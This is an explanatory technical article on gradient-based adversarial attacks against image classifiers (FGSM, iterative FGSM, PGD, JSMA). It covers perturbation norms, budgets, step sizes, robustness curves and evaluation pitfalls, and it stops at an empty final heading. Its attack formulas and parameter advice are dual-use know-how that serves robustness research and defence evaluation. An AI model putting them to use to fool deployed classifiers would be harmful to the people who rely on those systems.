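# Fixed-step gradient attacks (FGSM, iterative FGSM and JSMA) and their hand-set parameters

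## Adversarial examples and how an attack is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs by amounts that a viewer could hardly see, and a well-known image classifier then labelled a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. Random noise does far less damage. When they added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could barely read them, accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

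The direction of a perturbation therefore matters more than its size. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version (I-FGSM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) are three widely used attacks that use the classifier's derivatives to choose which way to move the input. A person decides in advance how far to move it. Researchers run such attacks to score how well a model resists them, so the score depends on these hand-set parameters as well as on the model.

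### Changing the input instead of the weights

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label f(x). These probabilities also depend on the network's weights w, which training adjusts. A loss J(w, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. It is close to zero when the probability of y is close to one, and grows as that probability falls.

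Training adjusts a network's weights w to lower the loss J on fixed data, whereas an attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input x to raise the same loss. To choose the change, the attacker computes the input gradient ∇ₓJ(w, x, y), the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier attacks as taking gradients meant for the network's parameters and applying them to the input. The input gradient takes little computation because backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in training, also yields it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points this out when introducing FGSM, which takes one step of fixed length.

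Suppose the input gradient has the entry 3 for some pixel. Brightening that pixel by 0.01 then raises the loss by about 0.03. This figure is approximate because a derivative describes the loss only very close to x, and it doesn't show how far from x the estimate stays accurate. A network's output can change abruptly over a short distance. For example, Papernot and colleagues trained a toy network to compute the logical AND of two inputs after rounding each to 0 or 1. At (1, 0.37) its output is 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. At (1, 0.43) the correct answer is still 0, but the output is 0.95.

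### How large is a change?

Write δ for the change, so that the altered input is x + δ. To call δ small one needs a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

- The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any one value.
- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
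- The count of changed values, ‖δ‖₀, ignores how much each value moved. Researchers call it the L0 norm, although it is not strictly a norm in the mathematical sense.

For δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0), the max norm is 0.2, the Euclidean norm is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3, and the number of nonzero entries is 3.

The three measures can rank the same two changes differently. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1, a Euclidean norm of 2.8 and a count of 784. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 by all three measures. The second change is therefore ten times as large as the first by the max norm, but only 1/784 as large by the count. Carlini and Wagner do not say which metric is best, and they note that no such metric perfectly matches what people perceive as similar. Some data suit one measure better than another. With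 yes-or-no features, for instance, counting the changes makes more sense than limiting how far each value moves.

Some papers scale pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and others keep the original 0 to 255, so "ε = 8" in one paper and "ε = 0.031" in another can be the same limit, 8/255. Counts of changed pixels are also ambiguous for colour images, because each pixel has three channels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its channels differs, whereas counting each channel value separately could give up to three for the same pixel.

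### Two problems an attack can solve

With a norm in hand, there are two natural things to ask of an attacker. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares more than 100 attack implementations, sort attacks by which of the two they address. A fixed-budget attack takes a limit ε, the perturbation budget, and searches for the most damaging change within it:

maximise J(w, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

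Here p specifies the norm (0, 2 or ∞), d is the number of input values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. The attacker wants a wrong label but uses the loss as a substitute, because the label changes abruptly and so has no useful derivative.

A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round and searches for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

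The minimum-norm problem is the older formulation. Szegedy and colleagues used the Euclidean norm and minimised a weighted sum of the change's size and the loss, because gradient methods cannot handle the condition on the label directly. A solution to the minimum-norm problem shows whether an attack can succeed at every ε, while a fixed-budget attack tests only one. Cinà and colleagues find the threshold by repeating a fixed-budget attack, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success, then narrowing the range by binary search.

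In their classification, FGSM, I-FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) are fixed-budget attacks. The max-norm form of PGD is I-FGSM, usually started from a random point inside the budget. JSMA counts as a minimum-norm attack because it keeps altering a few more values until the label changes, though it also stops if it reaches a cap.

Both formulas above describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack must produce a particular label t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t and the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. Either kind of attack may assume white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the network and its weights, which the attacker needs to compute an input gradient. An attacker with black-box access has at most partial information, such as the network's outputs for inputs the attacker submits. *On Evaluating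 Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises evaluators to assume white-box access. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not necessarily the reverse.

### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the rules allow. Let δ*(x) be the smallest change that makes the model wrong on x, with size zero if the model is wrong already. Then

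ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with ‖δ*(x)‖ₚ > ε) ÷ (number of test inputs)

Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness curve. It starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one permits. Carlini and colleagues observe that in the max norm, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

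Papers often report only a single point on the curve because it is easier. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one threshold. A single point can mislead when curves cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found pairs of defended models in which one was more robust at the customary budget and the other was more robust at larger budgets, so neither was more robust overall. Similarly, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attack that does well at one ε may do poorly at another.

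### Settings that define the question, and settings that only search

Every attack has parameters to choose, and they are of two kinds. Some, such as the norm and the budget, belong to the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Changing these changes the true robust accuracy, because robust accuracy is defined for a particular threat model. The other parameters control only the search for adversarial examples. Changing them can greatly alter the measured robust accuracy but doesn't affect the true value.

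| Setting | What it fixes | Group |
|---|---|---|
| ε, perturbation budget | the largest allowed change, in a stated norm | threat model |
| α, step size | how far one iteration moves each value | search |
| N, step count | how many iterations the attack runs | search |
| Υ, maximum distortion (JSMA) | the share of values that may change | threat model |
| θ, feature change (JSMA) | how much a chosen value changes at a time | partly both |

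θ resists sorting. If the rules limit only the number of altered pixels, a pixel may go anywhere between black and white, and θ is just a step size. But Papernot and colleagues also treat it as something that human perception limits, since a large jump in a pixel is easier to notice. Where an application restricts how far each value may move, θ helps to define what the attacker is allowed to do. Υ is not perfectly clean either. In their digit experiments it also sets the maximum number of iterations: at two pixels per iteration, a Υ of 10% of the 784 pixels allows 39 iterations.

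For white-box attacks, the case for leaving the step count out of the threat model seems stronger than the case for including it. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The extra steps take little compute, and a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations has the same worst-case accuracy as one that falls to zero after 10. One reason to include the step count is that computation costs money, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) leans this way. It plots accuracy against the number of iterations as well as against the budget, and counts the defence that lasts longer as more resistant. The iteration plot is still useful as a description of how hard the search was.

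### Why a failed attack proves little

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the altered input, confirming the wrong label and measuring the change. A failed attack is inconclusive, because the search may have missed an adversarial example that exists within the budget. Finding out for certain is generally infeasible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no efficient general method is known. Evaluators therefore run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a poor choice of step size or number of iterations raises it, which makes the model look safer than it is.

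Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an adversarial example exists within ε for 50 of those 90. Its true robust accuracy is 40%. A well-set attack finds adversarial examples for 45 of the 50, giving a measured robust accuracy of 45%. The same attack with steps too short to get near the edge of the budget finds them for only 15, giving 75%. The model and ε are the same in both tests, so the 30-point difference comes entirely from the search settings. A second model with a true robust accuracy of 50%, properly tested and scored at 52%, would look much worse than the first model scored at 75%.

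The loss under a particular attack is systematically lower than the worst-case loss, and only a better search narrows the gap; more test images do not. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrast this with ordinary testing, where the loss on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. When they ran stronger attacks on published defences, one defence's score fell from 75% to below 10%, and another's fell from 75% to zero. While attacks overstate robustness, mathematical certificates give guaranteed lower bounds on it, but Croce and colleagues find that these bounds are often far too low.

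Gradient masking is a frequent cause of failed attacks. It occurs when a model's gradients vanish or do not point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples. Gradient attacks then fail even though those examples still exist.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. The defence adds random noise to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it had a robust accuracy of 61.8% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a max-norm budget of 8/255. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered that to 54.0%. The researchers then crafted examples on a copy of the model with a simpler rule for combining predictions, averaged gradients over many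 random draws, and changed the loss and the number of steps, which lowered robust accuracy to about 11%. The budget was 8/255 throughout, so the total drop of about 50 points came from a stronger search for adversarial examples.

Their paper also records the opposite mistake. The first version of the attack ran in stages, and a bug made it measure each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so after k stages a pixel could have moved by k × 8/255. Successes outside the budget do not count against the defence, so a score that includes them is no longer a valid upper bound. The corrected version saved the finished images to disk, and a separate script checked them against the original data.

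## The fast gradient sign method: one step of fixed length

The fast gradient sign method computes one input gradient and moves every input value by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it in 2014 by replacing the loss with a linear approximation and finding the change that raises this approximation most when no input value may move by more than ε. This gives the direction for each value, but a person has to choose ε.

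### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓJ(w, x, y). Close to x, the loss is approximately linear in the change δ:

J(w, x + δ, y) ≈ J(w, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum that follows it. A max-norm limit lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, and the attacker can therefore maximise each product gᵢδᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative it is δᵢ = −ε. If gᵢ is zero the choice makes no difference, and by convention that value stays put. Together these choices give

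x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(w, x, y))

Each value contributes ε|gᵢ| to the predicted rise in the loss, so the total is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁ for short. For g = (3, −1, 0.2, 0) and ε = 0.01, the change is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, 0) and the predicted rise is 0.042.

The attack takes a few lines of code. The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) adds ε times the sign of the gradient to the image, then clips every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1.

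The method uses the sign of the gradient because it limits the change in the max norm, which applies to each value separately. A Euclidean limit applies to all the values together, and the best change is then ε · g/‖g‖₂, which is proportional to the gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) calls this version the fast gradient method. The same ε allows a much larger change under the max-norm limit, because moving all d values by ε produces a Euclidean length of ε√d. Dong and colleagues therefore multiplied their max-norm limit by √d when they ran the Euclidean attack.

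### An exact case: logistic regression

For logistic regression, the approximation still finds the most damaging change. The model separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, with a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x + b. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right, and the loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) falls as the margin grows, so the most damaging change is the one that lowers the margin most.

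A change δ alters the margin by y(w·δ). By the same value-by-value argument as before, the lowest margin within the budget comes from δ = −εy · sign(w), which reduces the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The gradient of the loss is −y·w times a positive number, so FGSM makes this change. The loss is curved, but it depends on the input only through the margin, which is linear, so the worst direction is the same at every distance. Clipping to the valid range can reduce the drop in margin, but the clipped step is still the worst change allowed.

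If an input's margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁, no max-norm change of size ε can alter a logistic regression model's prediction. Anyone can check this without running an attack, which is not true of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

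### Why many small changes add up

If the mean absolute weight is m, then ‖w‖₁ = md, and the step shifts the weighted sum by εmd. With m = 0.02 and ε = 0.25, a digit image of 784 pixels gives a shift of 0.25 × 0.02 × 784 = 3.92, which can lower a logistic model's confidence in the right class from 95% to 27%. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with the same m, ε = 0.007 gives a shift of about 21, although each value changes far less than in the digit image.

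Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has absolute value 0.02 and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift grows with √d instead of d. This shift is 0.14 for the digit and about 0.05 for the photograph. The comparison between the images assumes that the mean weight stays at 0.02 as the input grows. If weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d, the FGSM shift grows only as √d.

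Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this arithmetic is the main reason adversarial examples exist. They argued that networks are too linear because, to make training easier, designers choose components that behave linearly. Two such components are the ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions. Earlier researchers had speculated that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, along with overfitting.

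They had other evidence besides the attack's success. When they moved one digit image along its FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. For comparison, they attacked a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near learned centres. At ε = 0.25 it got 55.4% of digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. They also tested a linear softmax classifier on adversarial examples made on a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

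This is evidence that linearity is a large part of the cause, at least for small networks on digits, but not that it is the whole cause. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their hypothesis didn't explain some of the shared mistakes. A ReLU network is also only piecewise linear, so the slope measured at x can change before the input reaches the edge of the budget.

### Why the length must come from outside

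The predicted rise in the loss, ε‖g‖₁, is proportional to ε, so it keeps growing as the step gets longer. FGSM therefore always takes the largest step the limit allows, except where clipping shortens it or the gradient is zero.

In logistic regression, where the margin is linear in the input, the smallest step that can change the label is ε = margin/‖w‖₁, which brings the margin to zero. Applying the same calculation to a neural network assumes that the slope of the logits stays constant up to the decision boundary. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, warn that this assumption can make the estimate of the change needed too large or too small.

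Curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes, could supply a length. Let c be the second derivative of the loss along the direction sign(g). After a step of length t, the loss has risen by about

‖g‖₁t + ½ct²

If c is negative, this curve peaks at t = ‖g‖₁/|c|. With ‖g‖₁ = 10 and c = −100, the best step is 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.5. A step of 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, whereas the linear model predicts a rise of 2. If c is zero or positive, the curve has no peak, so the step length must again be chosen by hand.

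Attackers seldom use second derivatives because they take a lot of computation and often add little. The table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has d² entries, which is 614,656 for the digit image and about 22.7 billion for the photograph. An attack can avoid storing the table by computing its product with one vector at a time, but Yao and colleagues say even these products take a great deal of computation for deep networks. If all of a network's activations are ReLUs, the Hessian of the logits is zero almost everywhere, so a quadratic model of the logits is no better than a linear one.

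Yao and colleagues measured the benefit of second-order steps on CIFAR-10, using networks with Swish, a smooth activation function that has curvature. Against a version of the AlexNet image classifier, two steps of their first-order attack reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 28.2%, and two second-order steps reduced it to 27.0%. After ten steps, accuracy was 0.46% with the first-order attack and 0.44% with the second-order attack. The second-order attack also needed a limit on the size of each step, because a quadratic approximation fails far from x too. Yao and colleagues set this limit by hand in this comparison.

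### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these error rates for networks without any defence:

| Model | Data and scaling | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

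On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white and about eight times the budget of 8/255 now customary on CIFAR-10. The ε of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed data, where it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and not to the 0-to-1 pixel scale. In the best-known example, a step of 0.007 changed the GoogLeNet classifier's label for an ImageNet photograph from "panda" to "gibbon".

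These numbers are historically useful because they showed that a single step, requiring little computation, could defeat the networks of the time. But each measures robustness at only one budget, which the researchers chose. Inkawhich's tutorial tests a small convolutional network on MNIST at several budgets. The network's accuracy is 99.1% without an attack, 87.4% at ε = 0.1, 48.6% at 0.2, 27.2% at 0.25 and 14.1% at 0.3. The user sets the list of ε values by hand.

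### What taking the sign discards

In the four-value example above, the first pixel affects the loss 15 times as strongly as the third, yet both move by 0.01. The sign reduces each entry of the gradient to +1, −1 or 0. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) measures the resulting change of direction by the cosine of the angle between g and its sign:

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√‖g‖₀ · ‖g‖₂)

For g = (3, −1, 0.2, 0), the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g) is 0.77, so the angle is about 40 degrees. The cosine equals 1 only when all nonzero entries of g have the same absolute value.

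Under a max-norm limit, that deviation doesn't make the linear solution worse, because a pixel with a small gradient can move by the full ε without reducing how far other pixels can move. Scaling the gradient so that its largest entry equals ε keeps the proportions but moves pixels with smaller gradients by less than ε, so the predicted rise in the example falls from 0.042 to 0.033. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared these two steps on small fully connected networks trained on MNIST. At the same nominal ε, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the scaled gradient.

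The difference also distorted their comparison of defences. When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the network trained on scaled-gradient examples looked the most robust because it faced the weakest attack. Under FGSM at the largest budget, its accuracy fell by 72.1 points, close to the 85.6 points lost without any defence, while the network trained on FGSM examples lost 32.6 points.

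Measured by Euclidean distance, however, the sign step is larger than it needs to be. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) tested a logistic regression model with a step that multiplied the gradient by 100, which preserved more of the gradient's magnitudes than taking its sign does. The error rate was 58.9%, compared with 59.1% for FGSM, while the average Euclidean distortion fell from 4.57% to 4.00%. FGSM had changed pixels with almost no influence on the output, which added to the distortion but added little to the error.

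Gradient magnitudes may help a little even under the max norm when an attack takes several steps. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran seven steps against a defended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Signed steps left the network with 43.19% accuracy, and raw-gradient steps left it with 44.54%. They traced the gap to pixels that stayed well inside the budget. Signed steps took 86.9% of pixels to its edge, while raw steps took only 59.1%. A modified raw-gradient attack, which clipped a copy of the accumulated change instead of the change itself, lowered accuracy to 42.88%, only 0.3 points below the result for signed steps.

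### Targeted steps and label leaking

In a targeted attack on class t, the plus sign becomes a minus:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(w, x, t))

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016) set t either to a random class or to the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Neither choice requires the true label, which ordinary FGSM uses to compute the gradient. This difference mattered when they trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on one-step adversarial examples from ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of two such models, each tested with the attack used in its training, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale.

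| Attack in training and testing | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, using the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first model was more accurate under attack than without it. True robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, so the attack must have been helping the model. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. A label has leaked when the model correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. They attribute this to the simplicity of the FGSM transformation, which a model can learn to recognise and use to infer the label.

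In logistic regression, for example, the change is −εy · sign(w), which is one fixed pattern for the first class and its negative for the second. A more flexible model that learned to detect this pattern could identify the class without using the digit itself.

The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label and with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Kurakin and colleagues advise against evaluating robustness with the original FGSM and suggest replacing the true label with the model's predicted label. If the model already classifies an image correctly, the two labels are the same and the replacement changes nothing. A step towards the least likely class avoids using the true label even then.

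Leaking can also go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples, and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few to stand out among the errors that the attack caused. The most obvious symptom of leaking is higher accuracy under attack than on the original images. Inkawhich's code would hide this symptom, because it skips images that the model already misclassifies and counts them as errors, so the measured accuracy under attack cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

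FGSM is still used as a test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the primary gradient-based check and applies it to models hardened by training on FGSM examples. Kurakin and colleagues found label leaking in this combination, so a good score needs confirmation from another attack.

### When a larger step fails

Accuracy under FGSM can rise as the budget grows, even though true robust accuracy never does. FGSM tests only one point, at the full distance, so a longer step can pass over a region where the model is wrong and land where it is right again. For the curved loss described earlier, a step of 0.1 raises the loss but a step of 0.2 does not.

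Dong and colleagues observed the effect on a normally trained Inception v3. As they raised ε from 1 to 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, iterative attacks soon reached a 100% success rate, while FGSM's success rate fell once the perturbation was large. They attributed the fall to the assumption of linearity. Kurakin and colleagues found a smaller reversal when they applied the least-likely-class step to an undefended network, whose accuracy on 50,000 images rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. For ordinary FGSM, they reported error rates of about 63% to 69% for every ε between 2 and 32, so a sixteenfold increase in ε made little difference.

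Training on single-step examples can make the reversal much worse. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) tested 100 points along the FGSM direction for each image. They looked for images that a CIFAR-10 network classified correctly both unaltered and after a full step of 8/255, but incorrectly somewhere in between. Such images became common at the point in training when accuracy against a multi-step attack collapsed. Kim and colleagues conclude that the fixed step length is at fault, since a shorter step in the same direction would have fooled the network.

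Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack's success rate rises with the perturbation budget, and treat any fall as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. With FGSM, the fall may come from the method itself, even if the code is correct. Carlini and Wagner note that its designers meant it to be fast, not to find the smallest adversarial change.

A partial remedy is to try shorter steps too. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, describes a version of FGSM that tries steps of length ε_step, 2ε_step, 3ε_step and so on until the label changes or the length exceeds ε_max. If ε_step is held constant, raising ε_max can no longer lower the success rate, because the attack still tries all the shorter steps first. However, the user must set two lengths instead of one, and the attack still searches only along a single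 line from the original image.

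## Iterative FGSM: step size, number of steps and clipping

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) replaces the single long step of FGSM with several short ones and computes a new input gradient before each, so the update can change direction as the gradient changes. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it as the basic iterative method (BIM), a name many papers still use. Besides ε, the user must choose a step size α and a step count N. A poor choice can make the attack weaker than FGSM, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports for security data.

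### The algorithm

The attack starts from the original input, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(w, xₙ, y)))

Clipping keeps every value inside both the budget and the valid pixel range. With pixels from 0 to 255, the rule for each value is

Clip(x′) = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

If a pixel starts at 250 and ε is 8, it can take any value from 242 to 255. The limits depend on the original x, not on the previous step, so the total change never exceeds ε, however many steps the attack takes. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so N steps take about N times as much computation as FGSM.

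Kurakin and colleagues also gave a targeted version. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, so an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. To produce more serious mistakes, they repeated the targeted step towards y_LL, the class that the network considers least likely for the original image:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(w, xₙ, y_LL)))

They used α = 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can store, and set the number of steps to

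N = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε)

For ε = 8 the two expressions give 12 and 10, so the attack runs for 10 steps. Both give 20 at ε = 16; the second is smaller below that value and the first is smaller above it. Kurakin and colleagues called this rule a heuristic. It allows enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable.

### How far N steps can go

One step moves a value by at most α, so N steps move it by at most Nα, the maximum displacement. Starting from the original input, a value can reach the edge of the budget only if

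Nα ≥ ε

*Mitigating Deep Learning Vulnerabilities from Adversarial Examples Attack in the Cybersecurity Domain* (2019) includes the same condition in its definition of the attack, requiring a step size of at least ε/k for k steps. If N steps of size α add up to less than ε, the attack searches only the changes allowed by a budget of Nα, although a paper may report the result under the larger ε. Software doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists ε, the step size and the number of steps as separate inputs.

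Meeting the condition does not guarantee that a value reaches the edge, because the sign of its gradient may change between steps. If k of the N steps go backwards and no clipping occurs, the value ends (N − 2k)α from its starting point. Ten steps of 0.8 can move a value by at most 8, so at ε = 8 a single backward step leaves it only 6.4 from its starting point. With ten steps of 2, a value can take three backward steps and still reach the edge.

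The most damaging change to a pixel is sometimes smaller than the budget allows, and Kurakin and colleagues noticed that their iterative attacks sometimes left pixels short of the limit. The condition only ensures that the attack can use the whole budget where that raises the loss.

### An example in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number, and let t be its displacement from the original value. The budget is ε = 0.1. The loss rises until t = 0.045 and then falls, and the model is wrong only when t is between 0.03 and 0.06. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the slope, so these facts determine every path:

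| Attack | Positions visited | Final position | Model's answer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | 0.1 | right |
| 10 steps of 0.07 | 0.07, 0, 0.07, 0, … | 0 | right |
| 10 steps of 0.002 | 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, … | 0.02 | right |
| 10 steps of 0.02 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.04, … | 0.04 | wrong |
| 10 steps of 0.025 | 0.025, 0.05, 0.025, 0.05, … | 0.05 | wrong |

Steps of 0.002 fail because the maximum displacement, Nα, is only 0.02. More steps would solve this, since the sixteenth reaches 0.032, which is far enough. Steps of 0.07 have a maximum displacement of 0.7, seven times the budget, but they fail because each step jumps over the whole region where the model is wrong. More steps don't help in this case, because a sign step doesn't get shorter near the peak.

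With steps of 0.025, whether the attack succeeds depends on the exact number of steps. It succeeds with ten steps, which end at 0.05, where the model is wrong, but fails with nine or eleven, which end at 0.025, where the model is still right. An attack that checks the label after every step would succeed at the second step with any of these settings.

*Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes the same behaviour in attacks on vision-language models. With a fixed step size, the loss fell steadily at first, but later the attack alternated between success and failure. To fix this, the paper multiplies the step size by a constant below 1 at each iteration. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues had already reported in *WITCHcraft* (2019) that iterative FGSM without restarts is highly sensitive to the step size. They drew the step size at random, which beat ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST without extra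 computation. Other attacks, such as Auto-PGD, adjust the step size according to their progress (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026).

### What a random start changes

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began PGD from a random point inside the budget:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u uniform between −ε and ε

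The remaining steps are the same as in I-FGSM, because projection moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it, which under the max norm is the same as clipping. Mądry and colleagues took the sign of the gradient because the step size α is then the distance each pixel moves, which makes it simpler to choose.

I-FGSM follows the same path every time, so repeating it gives the same result. With a random start, each run can follow a different path, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does. In the one-dimensional example, one step of 0.07 from t = −0.02 reaches 0.05, where the model is wrong, while steps of the same size from 0.01 alternate between 0.08 and 0.01. If the loss rises all the way from −0.1 to 0.045, 40% of starting points are in the region of error or lead into it. Five random starts would then have about a 92% chance of finding it.

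A random start also helps when the gradient at the original input is zero. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) gives a version of BIM that starts from the original image and increases the squared distance between the image's internal representation and that of the original. The two representations are identical before the first step, so the squared distance and its gradient are both zero, and the algorithm as written never changes the image. Rounding differences may get it started in practice, but a small random change to the image at the start would avoid the problem.

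With a random start, however, the attack needs a larger maximum displacement, because a value that starts at one edge of the budget must move 2ε to reach the other. If the start is uniform, the share of values that can reach a given edge is Nα/(2ε), capped at 100%. An attack with Nα = ε can therefore move only half of the values to the edge indicated by the gradient.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only first derivatives would find much higher losses than PGD does. Restarts still lowered the accuracy of their defended MNIST network. At ε = 0.3, a 40-step attack left it with 93.2% accuracy after one run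 and 90.4% after 20, apparently because small differences in loss can change the predicted label of an image close to the decision boundary.

A random start can weaken an attack that takes only one gradient step. Adding a small random change before FGSM reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 32.7% to 25.1%, but raised the accuracy of a network trained on PGD examples from 56.1% to 60.3%.

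### Step rules in current use

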